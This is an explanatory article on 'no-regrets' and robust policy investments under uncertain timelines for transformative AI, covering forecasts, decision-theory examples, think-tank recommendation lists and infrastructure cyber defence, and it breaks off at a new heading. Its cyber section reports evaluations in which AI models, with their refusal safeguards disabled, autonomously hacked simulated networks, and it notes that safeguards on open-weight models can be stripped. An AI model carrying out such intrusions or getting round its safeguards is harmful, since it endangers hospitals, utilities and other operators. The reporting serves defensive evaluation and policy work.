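# No-regrets investments under uncertainty about when transformative AI arrives

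## What "no-regrets" means and why it is applied to AI

A no-regrets measure is one whose benefits cover its costs even if the uncertain event it also guards against never happens. For example, insulating a house can save enough on heating to repay the work whether or not the climate warms. The term comes from climate policy. Since 2025, writers on AI policy have applied it to uncertainty about when, or whether, AI will transform society. They want governments to start preparing without first settling that question. They usually propose investing in cyber defence of infrastructure, biosurveillance, grid resilience and technical expertise inside government.

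### The term in climate policy

Climate negotiators and scientists were using the phrase "no-regrets" by the mid-1990s. BuildingGreen's March 1996 op-ed *Some Thoughts on Global Warming* takes the phrase from a working-group report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, and its definition from the *Global Environmental Change Report*. That definition covers measures whose benefits, such as lower energy costs, at least equal their costs to society, "excluding any benefits associated with climate change mitigation". The op-ed's own example is energy conservation, which saves money, cuts sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from coal plants, and lowers the risk of oil spills. These benefits would be worth having even if scientists later showed that the planet was not warming.

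The excluding clause matters most, because it takes out of the sum the one quantity on which people disagree. Let C be the cost of a measure and S its stand-alone benefit, meaning what it yields with every AI-related benefit left out. Let A be the extra benefit if transformative AI arrives, and p the probability that it arrives while the measure is in place. The expected net benefit is then

S + pA − C.

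If S is at least as large as C, and A is not negative, the result cannot fall below zero whatever the value of p. A sceptic who puts p at 1 per cent and a forecaster who puts it at 60 per cent can vote for the same measure. (The proviso about A matters more for AI than for insulation. Some spending that pays for itself, on chip factories for instance, may also bring transformative AI closer.)

When S is smaller than C, the measure is a hedge, and the buyer accepts a loss in some worlds for a large gain in another. Suppose it costs 100, has a stand-alone benefit of 30, and would bring a further 1,000 if transformative AI arrived. It is worth buying only if p is above 7 per cent. It may be a much better purchase than a no-regrets measure that returns 105 on 100, but the buyer has to defend a view about p.

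A low-regret measure costs little if the event never happens. If a handful of officials draft an emergency plan for an AI incident and none occurs, their whole budget is wasted, but the budget is small. "Robust" is a looser term still. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the policy research organisation RAND, calls investments "robust-across-scenarios" when they have value whether advanced AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by a quite different technical route. A government laboratory for testing AI models could be robust without being no-regrets, because it could have some value in each of those cases but never repay its cost through benefits unrelated to AI.

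The term "no-regrets" is slightly misleading. In decision theory, regret is the gap in a given world between what a choice yields and what the best available choice would have yielded, so someone who invests only in measures whose benefits exceed their costs can still have high regret.

### How far apart the forecasts are

Transformative AI is AI that changes civilisation on the scale of the industrial revolution, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress. AI timelines are estimates of how long it will take to arrive. Here, "short" timelines are a few years and "long" timelines are a decade or more, but before the release of ChatGPT in 2022, people used "short" for ten to twenty years.

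The philosopher Toby Ord estimates when transformative AI will arrive in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought. He sets the threshold at civilisational change because plans mostly need to pay off before then, and those that mature later would probably be heavily disrupted. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five.

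Ord argues for such a wide spread because well-informed people still disagree. To hold a narrow range, a forecaster must believe that equally able colleagues with different evidence are almost certainly wrong. Many of those colleagues are themselves unsure, including those known for short timelines. The best-known example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a couple of years. Ord reproduces his forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, but a minister who heard only that year would think him far more certain than he was. His most likely year was 2028, yet he gave only a 27 per cent chance of arrival by then, and his 10th and 90th percentiles were 2027 and some year after 2050. Ord also splits the forecast by US presidential term: 28 per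 cent for the present one, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after, and 24 per cent for everything later.

Some of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median year for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 2116, 69 years later. Both medians were earlier than in the previous year's survey, which gave 2060 and 2164.

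The forecasts have kept changing, and during 2026 the best-documented ones moved earlier. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, forecasts when an AI system will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it, a milestone well short of transformative AI. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had moved to November 2027. Although the three share a model and much of their evidence, they still disagreed widely.

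| Forecaster (August 2026) | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The largest jump followed a report by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4 per cent chance. All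 six authors now expect that an AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that outdoes top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

Outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects more fundamentally that METR measured the automation of AI research and did not assess whether an automated AI researcher would soon produce AI that excels at everything else. People with long timelines doubt that step because progress in other fields may depend on data that has yet to be collected. Mowshowitz (2026),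 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the update but puts the probability of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

The remaining disagreement is about odds. In November, Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher known for longer timelines (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil put the chance of a runaway acceleration that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040. Both thought a 20 per cent chance was enough to make a serious plan necessary.

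Past forecasting errors give some guidance on whether to lean towards earlier or later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts in October. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only a little; reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well. Todd had forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but AI systems had reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem on the level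 of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous open questions in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

These errors, however, were about capability and revenue. The cautious forecasters were right about economic effects: most expected no large change in output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so a run of beaten benchmarks is good evidence that the technology is ahead of schedule but weaker evidence about when civilisation will change. Forecasters also have no record that anyone can check on when transformative AI will arrive. As Sarma and colleagues point out, that question concerns a single event that has not happened, and skill on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to it.

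### Clark's two lists

The "no regret" label entered this debate largely through one short essay. In March 2025 Jack Clark, in *Import AI 405*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, described a difficulty with his own policy work. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. He thought that powerful AI would probably arrive during the presidential administration then in office, yet he hesitated to back policies that would make sense only if he was right. So far he had argued for actions that help under short and long timelines alike, and he named four:

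- a third-party system for measuring and evaluating AI models
- closer government monitoring of the economy, so that officials can see the changes AI causes
- investment in chip manufacturing, electricity generation and the like
- more investment in the security of the companies that develop the most advanced AI

He called these minimal "no regret" actions, useful if powerful AI came in 2030, 2035 or 2040.

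Clark then asked whether no-regrets actions would be sufficient if powerful systems came at the end of 2026 or in 2027. His answer was "almost certainly not!" He gave three examples of actions that very short timelines might call for but that people would regret if the forecast proved wrong. Governments or companies could impose extreme security at AI laboratories, which would make working there miserable, slow the technology, and perhaps provoke a reaction in which the laboratories dropped the precautions. Lawmakers could require third-party testing before any model is released, which would cause friction in development and another backlash like the one in 2024 against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. People worried about AI could dramatise particular misuses to get policymakers' attention. If the danger then failed to appear, their audience would learn to ignore the next warning,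 and the publicity might also give someone the idea of trying the misuse.

Clark uses the term in a weaker sense than climate policy does. He considers three dates for the arrival of powerful AI and asks only whether an action helps under all of them. Applied to AI, the climate definition requires an action to be worthwhile even without its AI-related benefits, which is closer to assuming that powerful AI never arrives. Electricity generation may meet that definition, since people buy electricity anyway. It is less clear that a system for evaluating advanced AI models does, and "robust" may describe it better.

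Clark counts moderate security at AI developers among the actions nobody will regret, but extreme security among those that people might regret badly. It therefore makes little sense to label a whole category of spending as no-regrets, because whether people regret it depends on the size and design of the particular programme.

Clark's doubt that no-regrets measures will be enough has a precedent. According to the op-ed, when the IPCC wrote of no-regrets measures in its report, it was arguing that the evidence justified going beyond them. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar position for AI. They recommend investments that have value in every scenario, but warn that under the shortest credible timelines many of these would not mature in time to be useful. Clark treated powerful AI by 2027 as a worrying possibility. It has since become the central forecast of at least one serious group, so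 his question about whether no-regrets measures are enough is more pressing now than when he asked it.

### Three worlds and four measures

Any list of measures has to make sense under very different arrival dates, and three scenarios cover most of the range. In the early scenario, transformative AI arrives within about 3 years, by roughly the end of 2029. In the middle scenario, it arrives in about 10 years. In the late scenario, it does not arrive within 20 years, and may never arrive. Ord's distribution gives the early scenario about a 10% chance, and his median is slightly later than the middle scenario. Kokotajlo now thinks the early scenario is more likely than not. The surveyed researchers' median for the full automation of labour falls well within the late scenario.

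The three worlds differ in their circumstances as well as their dates. If transformative AI arrived early, governments, companies and technology would be roughly the same as today's. By 2035, Ord notes, there will have been two more US presidential elections, different companies may lead the field, and public feeling about AI may be much stronger. A programme designed around the firms and officials of 2026 could fit the early world well but be obsolete in the middle one.

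Four measures often come up as candidates that would be worthwhile in all three cases. Cyber defence of infrastructure means protecting hospitals, water utilities, power companies and similar services from intruders. Criminals already attack them, and capable AI makes attacks cheaper. Biosurveillance is the routine search for signs of outbreaks, for example in sewage or hospital samples. It would catch a natural epidemic as well as a pathogen made with an AI system's help. Grid resilience is the electricity network's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks such as storms or deliberate attacks. It overlaps only in part with the electricity generation on Clark's list, because a network with plenty of generating capacity can still fail when the lines come down.

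Technical expertise inside government means employing people who can judge for themselves what an AI system does, as staff at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) do when they test advanced models. It is the only one of the four that Sarma and colleagues name among their robust investments.

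## How to test a measure against early and late AI

It is hard to test a whole category of spending. "Invest in cyber defence" has neither a cost nor a completion date, but "pay for software updates at 200 rural hospitals over the next two years" has both. Once a proposal is that specific, five questions will test it:

1. What is its stand-alone benefit, and does that cover the cost?
2. What is its lead time, and in which of the three worlds would it be working before transformative AI arrives?
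3. Would it still work once attackers, companies and governments had advanced AI?
4. What harm could it do, including help to attackers or to AI development?
5. What else could the same money buy?

Estimating the stand-alone benefit takes only ordinary evidence, such as records of past power cuts, and engineers can usually estimate the lead time. People will disagree more about whether a measure will keep working or do harm, because that depends on what advanced AI could do. The comparison with other uses of the money comes last because the rival proposals must first go through the same questions.

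### One measure, five questions

Suppose a government could build a radio network for ambulance and fire crews that keeps working when the mobile phone network fails. It would cost £100 million, take two years to build, and then prevent £20 million of harm a year from storms and equipment faults. These figures are invented. If transformative AI did not arrive for 20 years, the network would be in service for 18 of them and prevent £360 million of harm. That is far more than it cost, so the network is a no-regrets measure by the climate definition.

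Leaving out every AI-related benefit can understate a measure's value in the late world. People already use AI to attack networks and will presumably continue even if transformative AI never arrives, so protection against these attacks has some value there too. It is still better to leave that value out at first and add it later as a separate figure.

The radio network would be ready before transformative AI arrives in all three worlds, but only by about a year in the early world. It would have prevented £20 million of harm by the time AI arrives in the early world, and £160 million in the middle world. Nobody knows what its benefits would be after that, because ambulance crews might still need the radios or might have something much better. Climate policy does not have this problem, since people in a warmer world still heat their houses and insulation still saves them money. For AI, the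 payback period therefore matters as well as the lead time. The network recovers its cost seven years after the decision to build it, which is too late for the early world if benefits after AI arrives are not counted. Ignoring those benefits entirely is probably too harsh, but an analyst should say how much of the benefit falls after each arrival date.

In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord shows how to discount the value of options that take a long time to produce results. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect on the world and that there is a one-in-five chance transformative AI arrives first, so he would multiply the book's expected value by 80 per cent. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after this adjustment, because the best option is often several times better than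 the next one. A forecaster who thought transformative AI more likely than not within those five years would cut the book's value by more than half. The discount assumes that work completed too late is worth nothing, which is truer of a book about preparing for AI than of a radio network.

A long lead time is not in itself a reason to put a measure off. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note comparing arrival dates of 2027, 2035 and 2045, delaying slow work can have drawbacks even when the work pays off only under the later dates. A measure that takes ten years must start now to be ready around 2035.

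Some measures would stop working as AI improved. Sarma and colleagues report that the leading tests of AI ability often become useless within two years, because AI systems score close to the maximum. A government would therefore get longer use from paying a team to keep writing new tests than from buying a fixed set. Diplomacy can also be too slow. The radio network would probably keep working, as long as its control software did not depend on the systems an intruder would attack first.

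In the formula S + pA − C, the extra benefit A can be negative. Suppose a measure returns 20 more than it costs without counting AI, but does 200 worth of harm if transformative AI arrives, because it gives attackers a tool or brings the technology forward before anyone is ready. Its expected net benefit is 20 − 200p, which is a loss once p passes 10 per cent. A sceptic who puts p at 1 per cent would support it and a forecaster who puts p at 60 per cent would oppose it, so it loses the main attraction of a no-regrets measure, which is that people can support it without agreeing on p.

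Sarma and colleagues list several less visible harms that could follow from badly designed regulation, including compliance costs that large companies can bear but new ones cannot, limits that severely hamper defensive uses of current AI, and research that never starts. These harms are spread thinly and come late, so people tend to give them too little weight.

Sarma and colleagues also point out that anyone can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Comparing the precaution with other uses of the money guards against this, as long as those uses include ordinary spending unrelated to AI.

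We might conclude that the radio network pays for itself without AI and would be ready in all three worlds, though it might not recover its cost in the early one. It would probably keep working and has no obvious harms, so it is worth funding unless something better is available. If its stand-alone benefit had been less than its cost, it could still have been a low-regret measure or a hedge, but not a no-regrets investment.

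### Regret, and three meanings of "no-regrets"

Comparing a measure with its rivals is difficult when each does best in a different world. Decision theorists use regret for this. Let V(a, s) be the net value of action a in world s. The regret of a in s is

R(a, s) = [max over a′ of V(a′, s)] − V(a, s).

The term in brackets is the best result available in that world. Suppose a government can afford only one of three measures: patching known weaknesses in software (A), a network that is slow to build (B), or a bet on early AI (C). The values are again invented, and the last column uses probabilities of 0.3 for the late world, 0.5 for the middle and 0.2 for the early.

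| Option | Late | Middle | Early | Largest regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patching | 40 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 52 |
| B: slow-built network | 30 | 50 | 10 | 110 | 36 |
| C: bet on early AI | −20 | 0 | 120 | 60 | 18 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |

Patching beats doing nothing in every world. It is also the best option in the late and middle worlds, so its regret there is zero. In the early world, the bet yields 120 and patching only 50, so patching has a regret of 70. The bet has no regret in the early world and a regret of 60 in each of the others. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. A government that follows it would therefore choose the bet, which loses money in the late world and only breaks even in the middle one.

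With the probabilities in the last column, patching wins easily. The bet overtakes it only when the early world becomes likely enough. If the other two worlds share the remaining probability evenly, patching has an expected value of 50 whatever the chance of early AI, while the bet is worth 130p − 10, where p is that chance. The two are equal at 6/13, so the bet is better once early AI passes 46 per cent. An uneven split gives the same threshold, because the bet trails patching by 60 in both of the other worlds. Someone who shared Ord's forecast, with its 10 per cent chance of the early world, would choose patching, and someone who thought the early world more likely than not would choose the bet. (A real government could also split its money between the two.)

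"No-regrets" can therefore mean three things, and they can favor different measures. It can mean that a measure beats doing nothing in every world, as patching and the slow-built network do. It can mean that a measure has the smallest maximum regret, which is true only of the bet. Or it can mean that a measure has the highest expected value, which depends on the forecast. The climate definition is closest to the first meaning, and it is the best one to keep because people can apply it without agreeing on a forecast. But it is a weak test, since the slow-built network passes even though patching beats it in every world.

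Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but its result depends heavily on the most extreme number in the table. If the bet's value in the early world were 109 instead of 120, patching would have the smaller maximum regret, at 59 against 60. Nobody could estimate the value of a bet on transformative AI that precisely. In an online discussion, *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, one participant called this way of choosing "fanatically worst case-focused" and added that it would be arbitrary to leave out the least likely cases. Another accepted the objection but replied that researchers' methods for selecting relevant scenarios work better than guessing, though they still involve judgement.

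More strangely, the rule's choice between two options can depend on a third that it rejects. Suppose someone proposes a further option, worth 110 in the late world and nothing in the others. The bet's regret in the late world rises to 130, while patching's largest regret stays at 70, so the government should now choose patching instead of the bet. The new option has a maximum regret of 120, so nobody would choose it. Anyone who draws up a list of options can change the choice, deliberately or not, by including an option like this.

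The different rules may agree more often in practice than they do in an invented table. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ranked the capabilities governments would need in an AI crisis, and most of their decision rules gave nearly the same order. But they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and they describe the ranking as tentative.

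### How two institutes chose their lists

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has carried out one of the most explicit exercises of this kind. CFG's *AI Preparedness* recommends twenty policies for Europe, chosen from more than forty because they seemed to do well in five scenarios:

- Plateau: progress slows and AI spreads widely
- Big AI: a few companies dominate
- Arms Race: the United States and China compete and safety suffers
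- Diplomacy: an incident or strong evidence of danger leads governments to cooperate
- Takeoff: AI automates its own development

Seven CFG staff members independently scored every option from 1 to 3 for urgency, political tractability and difficulty of implementation. They then noted the scenarios in which the option would be especially valuable and any in which it could be counterproductive, recorded their overall confidence, and voted for a top ten. CFG kept the twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial, but did not automatically reject it, if three or more raters saw serious risks in particular scenarios or thought its value depended heavily on which future came about.

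It helps that the raters worked separately and looked for harm as well as benefit, and that CFG published its rules and acknowledges that the scores are subjective and only indicative. But the panel was small, with seven colleagues who probably share much of their outlook, and two of them could see serious harm in an option without triggering the flag. The scale was also coarse. All twenty surviving options received one of the top two ratings for urgency, six of them "very urgent" and fourteen "urgent". The list of six also differs between the executive summary and the conclusion. The summary includes hiring AI experts into government and research on making AI models harder to misuse, but the conclusion replaces them with simplifying digital regulation and strengthening Europe's position in semiconductors.

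The larger problem is that the exercise covers only some of the five questions. It doesn't estimate stand-alone benefit, and it counts cost only as one part of difficulty. Ten of the twenty options concern AI alone, so they probably have little stand-alone benefit. The scenarios differ mainly in who controls AI and how countries behave, and the urgency ratings don't compare lead times with arrival dates. The clearest case is completing a unified European capital market. CFG rates it very urgent and calls it essential for mobilising quickly in the Takeoff scenario, but also gives it the lowest score for political tractability and the highest for difficulty. If AI arrived early, the market would quite possibly still be incomplete.

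CFG's ratings are more useful where they differ between scenarios. CFG recommends that Europe work with Canada, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK on supply chains and AI standards. It rates this as essential in the Arms Race scenario but only of moderate value in Takeoff, where AI would advance faster than diplomats could negotiate. This comparison answers the third of the five questions and shows a government where the measure would help most.

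CFG also warns against picking individual items from its list, because some depend on others. A publicly run AI research centre modelled on CERN, for example, needs the computing power that another recommendation would provide. These dependencies are hard to reconcile with the claim that each option is robust. If a measure works only when a government adopts several others, it takes effect only once the slowest of them is ready, and its benefit may be close to zero until then. CFG concedes that its scoring does not capture these dependencies.

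The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, used a filter instead of scores. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace", or deliberately slow, the automation of AI research. In August, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, responded with 23 "low-regret" recommendations. They were not certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh its costs, as they admit in a shorter version, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They therefore looked for preparations that would be worth making anyway. Under the Institute for Progress criteria, a measure should:

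- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
- have low costs, or clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse

Four of these criteria are about harm, the subject on which CFG's scoring is least detailed. They cover effects that a simple sum of costs and benefits would miss, such as a rule that penalises the most careful company. The remaining criterion, about costs and benefits, comes closest to the climate definition, but it joins two different ideas with "or". It would accept both a low-cost measure with no other benefits, which is low-regret, and an expensive measure with clear benefits, which may be no-regrets.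 Readers of the list therefore cannot tell which kind a given recommendation is.

The baseline also differs from the climate one. The Institute for Progress asks whether a measure would be worthwhile if AI did not automate its own research, a scenario that can still include many other AI risks. The Institute justifies a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI partly because the agency would help the government understand those risks. That is a good reason to fund CAISI, but it is not a stand-alone benefit.

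The criteria also don't deal with lead time. Some recommendations, such as clearer roles for government agencies, need little more than a decision by the White House, while others depend on technology that hardly exists. For example, the Institute for Progress wants a consortium to develop ways for rival countries to check how each other's AI chips are used, but by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. The list also includes more electricity for AI and easier construction of data centres, on the argument that a longer US lead gives the country more time to manage the risks. Those measures would also directly speed up AI development, so they are low-regret only if the benefits of a longer lead outweigh the drawbacks of faster development.

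Any test would benefit from including option value, the worth of being able to make a good decision later. The Institute argues that if dangers appeared suddenly and nobody had prepared, politicians would be under pressure to act at once and might choose something crude, such as a ban on new data centres. Guidelines written in advance would be useful even if nobody followed them exactly, because officials and companies would already have thought about what to do. Option value does not fit easily into a table of costs and benefits, but it can justify a cheap plan even when the chance of using it is small.

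### What planning under deep uncertainty adds

Both exercises took a list of options and chose the best. Researchers who study decisions under "deep uncertainty" also identify the futures in which an option fails, and use them to redesign it. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely the various outcomes are, or how to value them. Transformative AI arguably meets all three conditions.

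Robust Decision Making, which RAND researchers developed around 2000, is the best-known method. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) describes it as using computers to reach better decisions without trying to make better predictions. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) illustrates it with a climate study by Robalino and Lempert (2000) that compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology, and the two together. Robalino and Lempert modelled an economy in which many different people and firms decide how much energy to use. They knew some of the inputs well but had only a range for others, so they used a search algorithm to pick out 1,611 combinations of plausible values. They then identified the five inputs that mattered most to the decision and calculated the regret of each policy as those five varied.

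They worked out which probabilities would favour which policy, without having to say how likely any of these futures was. The tax and subsidy together were better than the tax alone when there was at least a moderate chance of severe climate damage and at least a moderate chance that technologies get cheaper, or people learn about them, as they spread. The 46 per cent threshold in the invented table is the same kind of result with a single probability. Two officials who disagree about AI timelines can both accept the threshold and then argue only about whether the probability is above or below it, not about the exact year.

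The next step is to examine the failures. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* recommends asking what distinguishes the futures in which a plan fails from those in which it succeeds, and what would make it succeed in more of them. The slow-built network in the table does badly only when AI arrives before it is complete. A planner who noticed this might build it in stages, so that the places most at risk had a working part within a year. The staged version could be a better choice even if it cost more, but a panel that only scored the original proposal would never have considered it.

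These methods still involve probabilities. Analysts often prefer a policy that does well enough in most futures to one that is ideal in a single future, an approach philosophers call robust satisficing. Mogensen and Thorstad worry that measuring how many futures a policy does well in amounts to giving each future a probability, which deep uncertainty is supposed to rule out. They think this worry may have an answer, but it clearly applies to small sets of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues note that leaving the scenarios in their own work unweighted is not neutral, because the choice of scenarios then sets the weights. If CFG had included two versions of Takeoff and dropped Plateau, other options might have reached its final twenty.

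Mogensen and Thorstad also suggest that approval voting may offer a reason to settle for "good enough". In approval voting, voters support every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most support wins. Suppose each option in the table gets one vote for every world in which its regret is 20 or less. Patching and the slow-built network both get votes in the late and middle worlds, and only the bet gets one in the early world. Patching and the network therefore tie, although patching is better in every world. Before counting votes, an official who uses this approach should at least discard any option that another beats in every world.

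Planners can also change course as they learn more. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for AI systems that complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or that automate more than half of AI research. Either would undermine plans that assume AI will arrive late. They would use these signs to prompt a fresh assessment rather than an automatic response, since AI has already passed professional examinations and other thresholds without much change in policy. A government could therefore begin with patching and reconsider the bet on early AI when the evidence changed. That works only if the bet takes less time to set up than the warning allows. If it took two years to set up and the sign came one year before transformative AI, the government would have waited too long.

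## Cyber defence of infrastructure

Of the four candidates, cyber defence has the most obvious stand-alone benefit, because criminals and hostile governments already break into hospitals, water companies and government offices. But some kinds of cyber defence work take much longer than others. AI can now find software flaws and write repairs quickly and cheaply, but a power company may still need months or years to install a repair. If transformative AI may arrive early, money will do the most good when spent on the slow work, such as installing repairs.

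### From a flaw to an installed fix

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them, called vulnerabilities, let an intruder read data or take control. A researcher who finds one normally reports it privately to the software's maintainers. They check whether the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is, a step called triage. A programmer then writes a patch, a small change that removes the flaw, and tests that it breaks nothing else. The maintainers publish a new version, and everyone who uses the software has to install it.

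Researchers usually publish the details of a software flaw 90 days after finding it or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, according to an Anthropic update on its own patching programme. Users need the time after a patch to install it, because attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Anyone who has not installed the patch is therefore in more danger after its release than before.

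Security patches take longer to reach power stations, waterworks and hospitals than phones and laptops, which mostly update themselves overnight. These facilities depend on operational technology, the computers that run pumps, circuit breakers and other physical equipment. An article from the RSA Conference, a security industry event, describes how patches reach them. The maintainers of a shared piece of code release a new version. The company that built the pump controller or hospital scanner then adds that version to its product and repeats the safety tests. The operator waits for a maintenance window to install the update, and sometimes an engineer has to visit the site. Most hospitals and utilities cannot shorten this process because they cannot rebuild the products they buy.

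The first step, releasing the fix, can take months by itself. Electrical substations use a free code library called libIEC61850 to exchange data. After its maintainers publicly fixed one flaw, they took 76 days to issue a release that manufacturers could adopt. The maintainers of DCMTK, a library for medical images, fixed a flaw but never issued a numbered release with the fix. Nobody has reported an attack that used either flaw. But an attacker who read the code changes could have learned of the problem before any utility or hospital did, and AI makes it much easier to read code changes in bulk.

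Old equipment slows cyber defence. According to a summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, by the security company Xage, control equipment often stays in service for more than 20 years, some of it runs software that the maker may no longer support, and at some sites even a restart is unacceptable. A device that its maker no longer supports gets no new patches, so the operator can only replace it or cut it off from other networks.

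Many operators also have too few people to do any of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a volunteer project, focuses on "cyber-poor" organisations, which run life-saving services without the money, information or incentives to protect them. Outside researchers who find flaws may have nobody to tell, because many flaws in infrastructure software fall outside every programme for reporting them or rewarding their discovery (Thacker 2026, *Operation Floodlight*).

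### What AI has changed

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version then solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI responded by building harder networks. Zero Energy, the hardest so far, took five months to build with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none and followed many good defensive practices. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) gives the results for three OpenAI models, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test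 in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its test networks before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold out for much longer.

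Some test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the models a head start. The missing security team probably matters most, because AI-driven intrusions are currently often easy to notice. The test still shows that a well-configured network will not stop the best models if nobody is watching it.

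Another outside test was more reassuring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra is one of the two models that beat Zero Energy, so "hardened" must cover a wide range of defences. Some of these still work, and a buyer should ask which ones a proposal includes.

Attackers outside the laboratory do not have an Astra model without safeguards, but they do have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and whose safeguards a skilled user can remove. The strongest is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5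 to 81 per cent, still well above its predecessor's 33. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Kimi's score means that most of the routine hacking skill is now freely available, though it does not mean that Kimi could take over a network like Zero Energy.

Real attacks have changed less than those in tests. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a clear increase since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers ran automated hacking software on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC thought that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of the incidents. AI had made it easy to search everywhere, continuously, for forgotten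 passwords and unprotected connections.

### Replacing encryption before it fails

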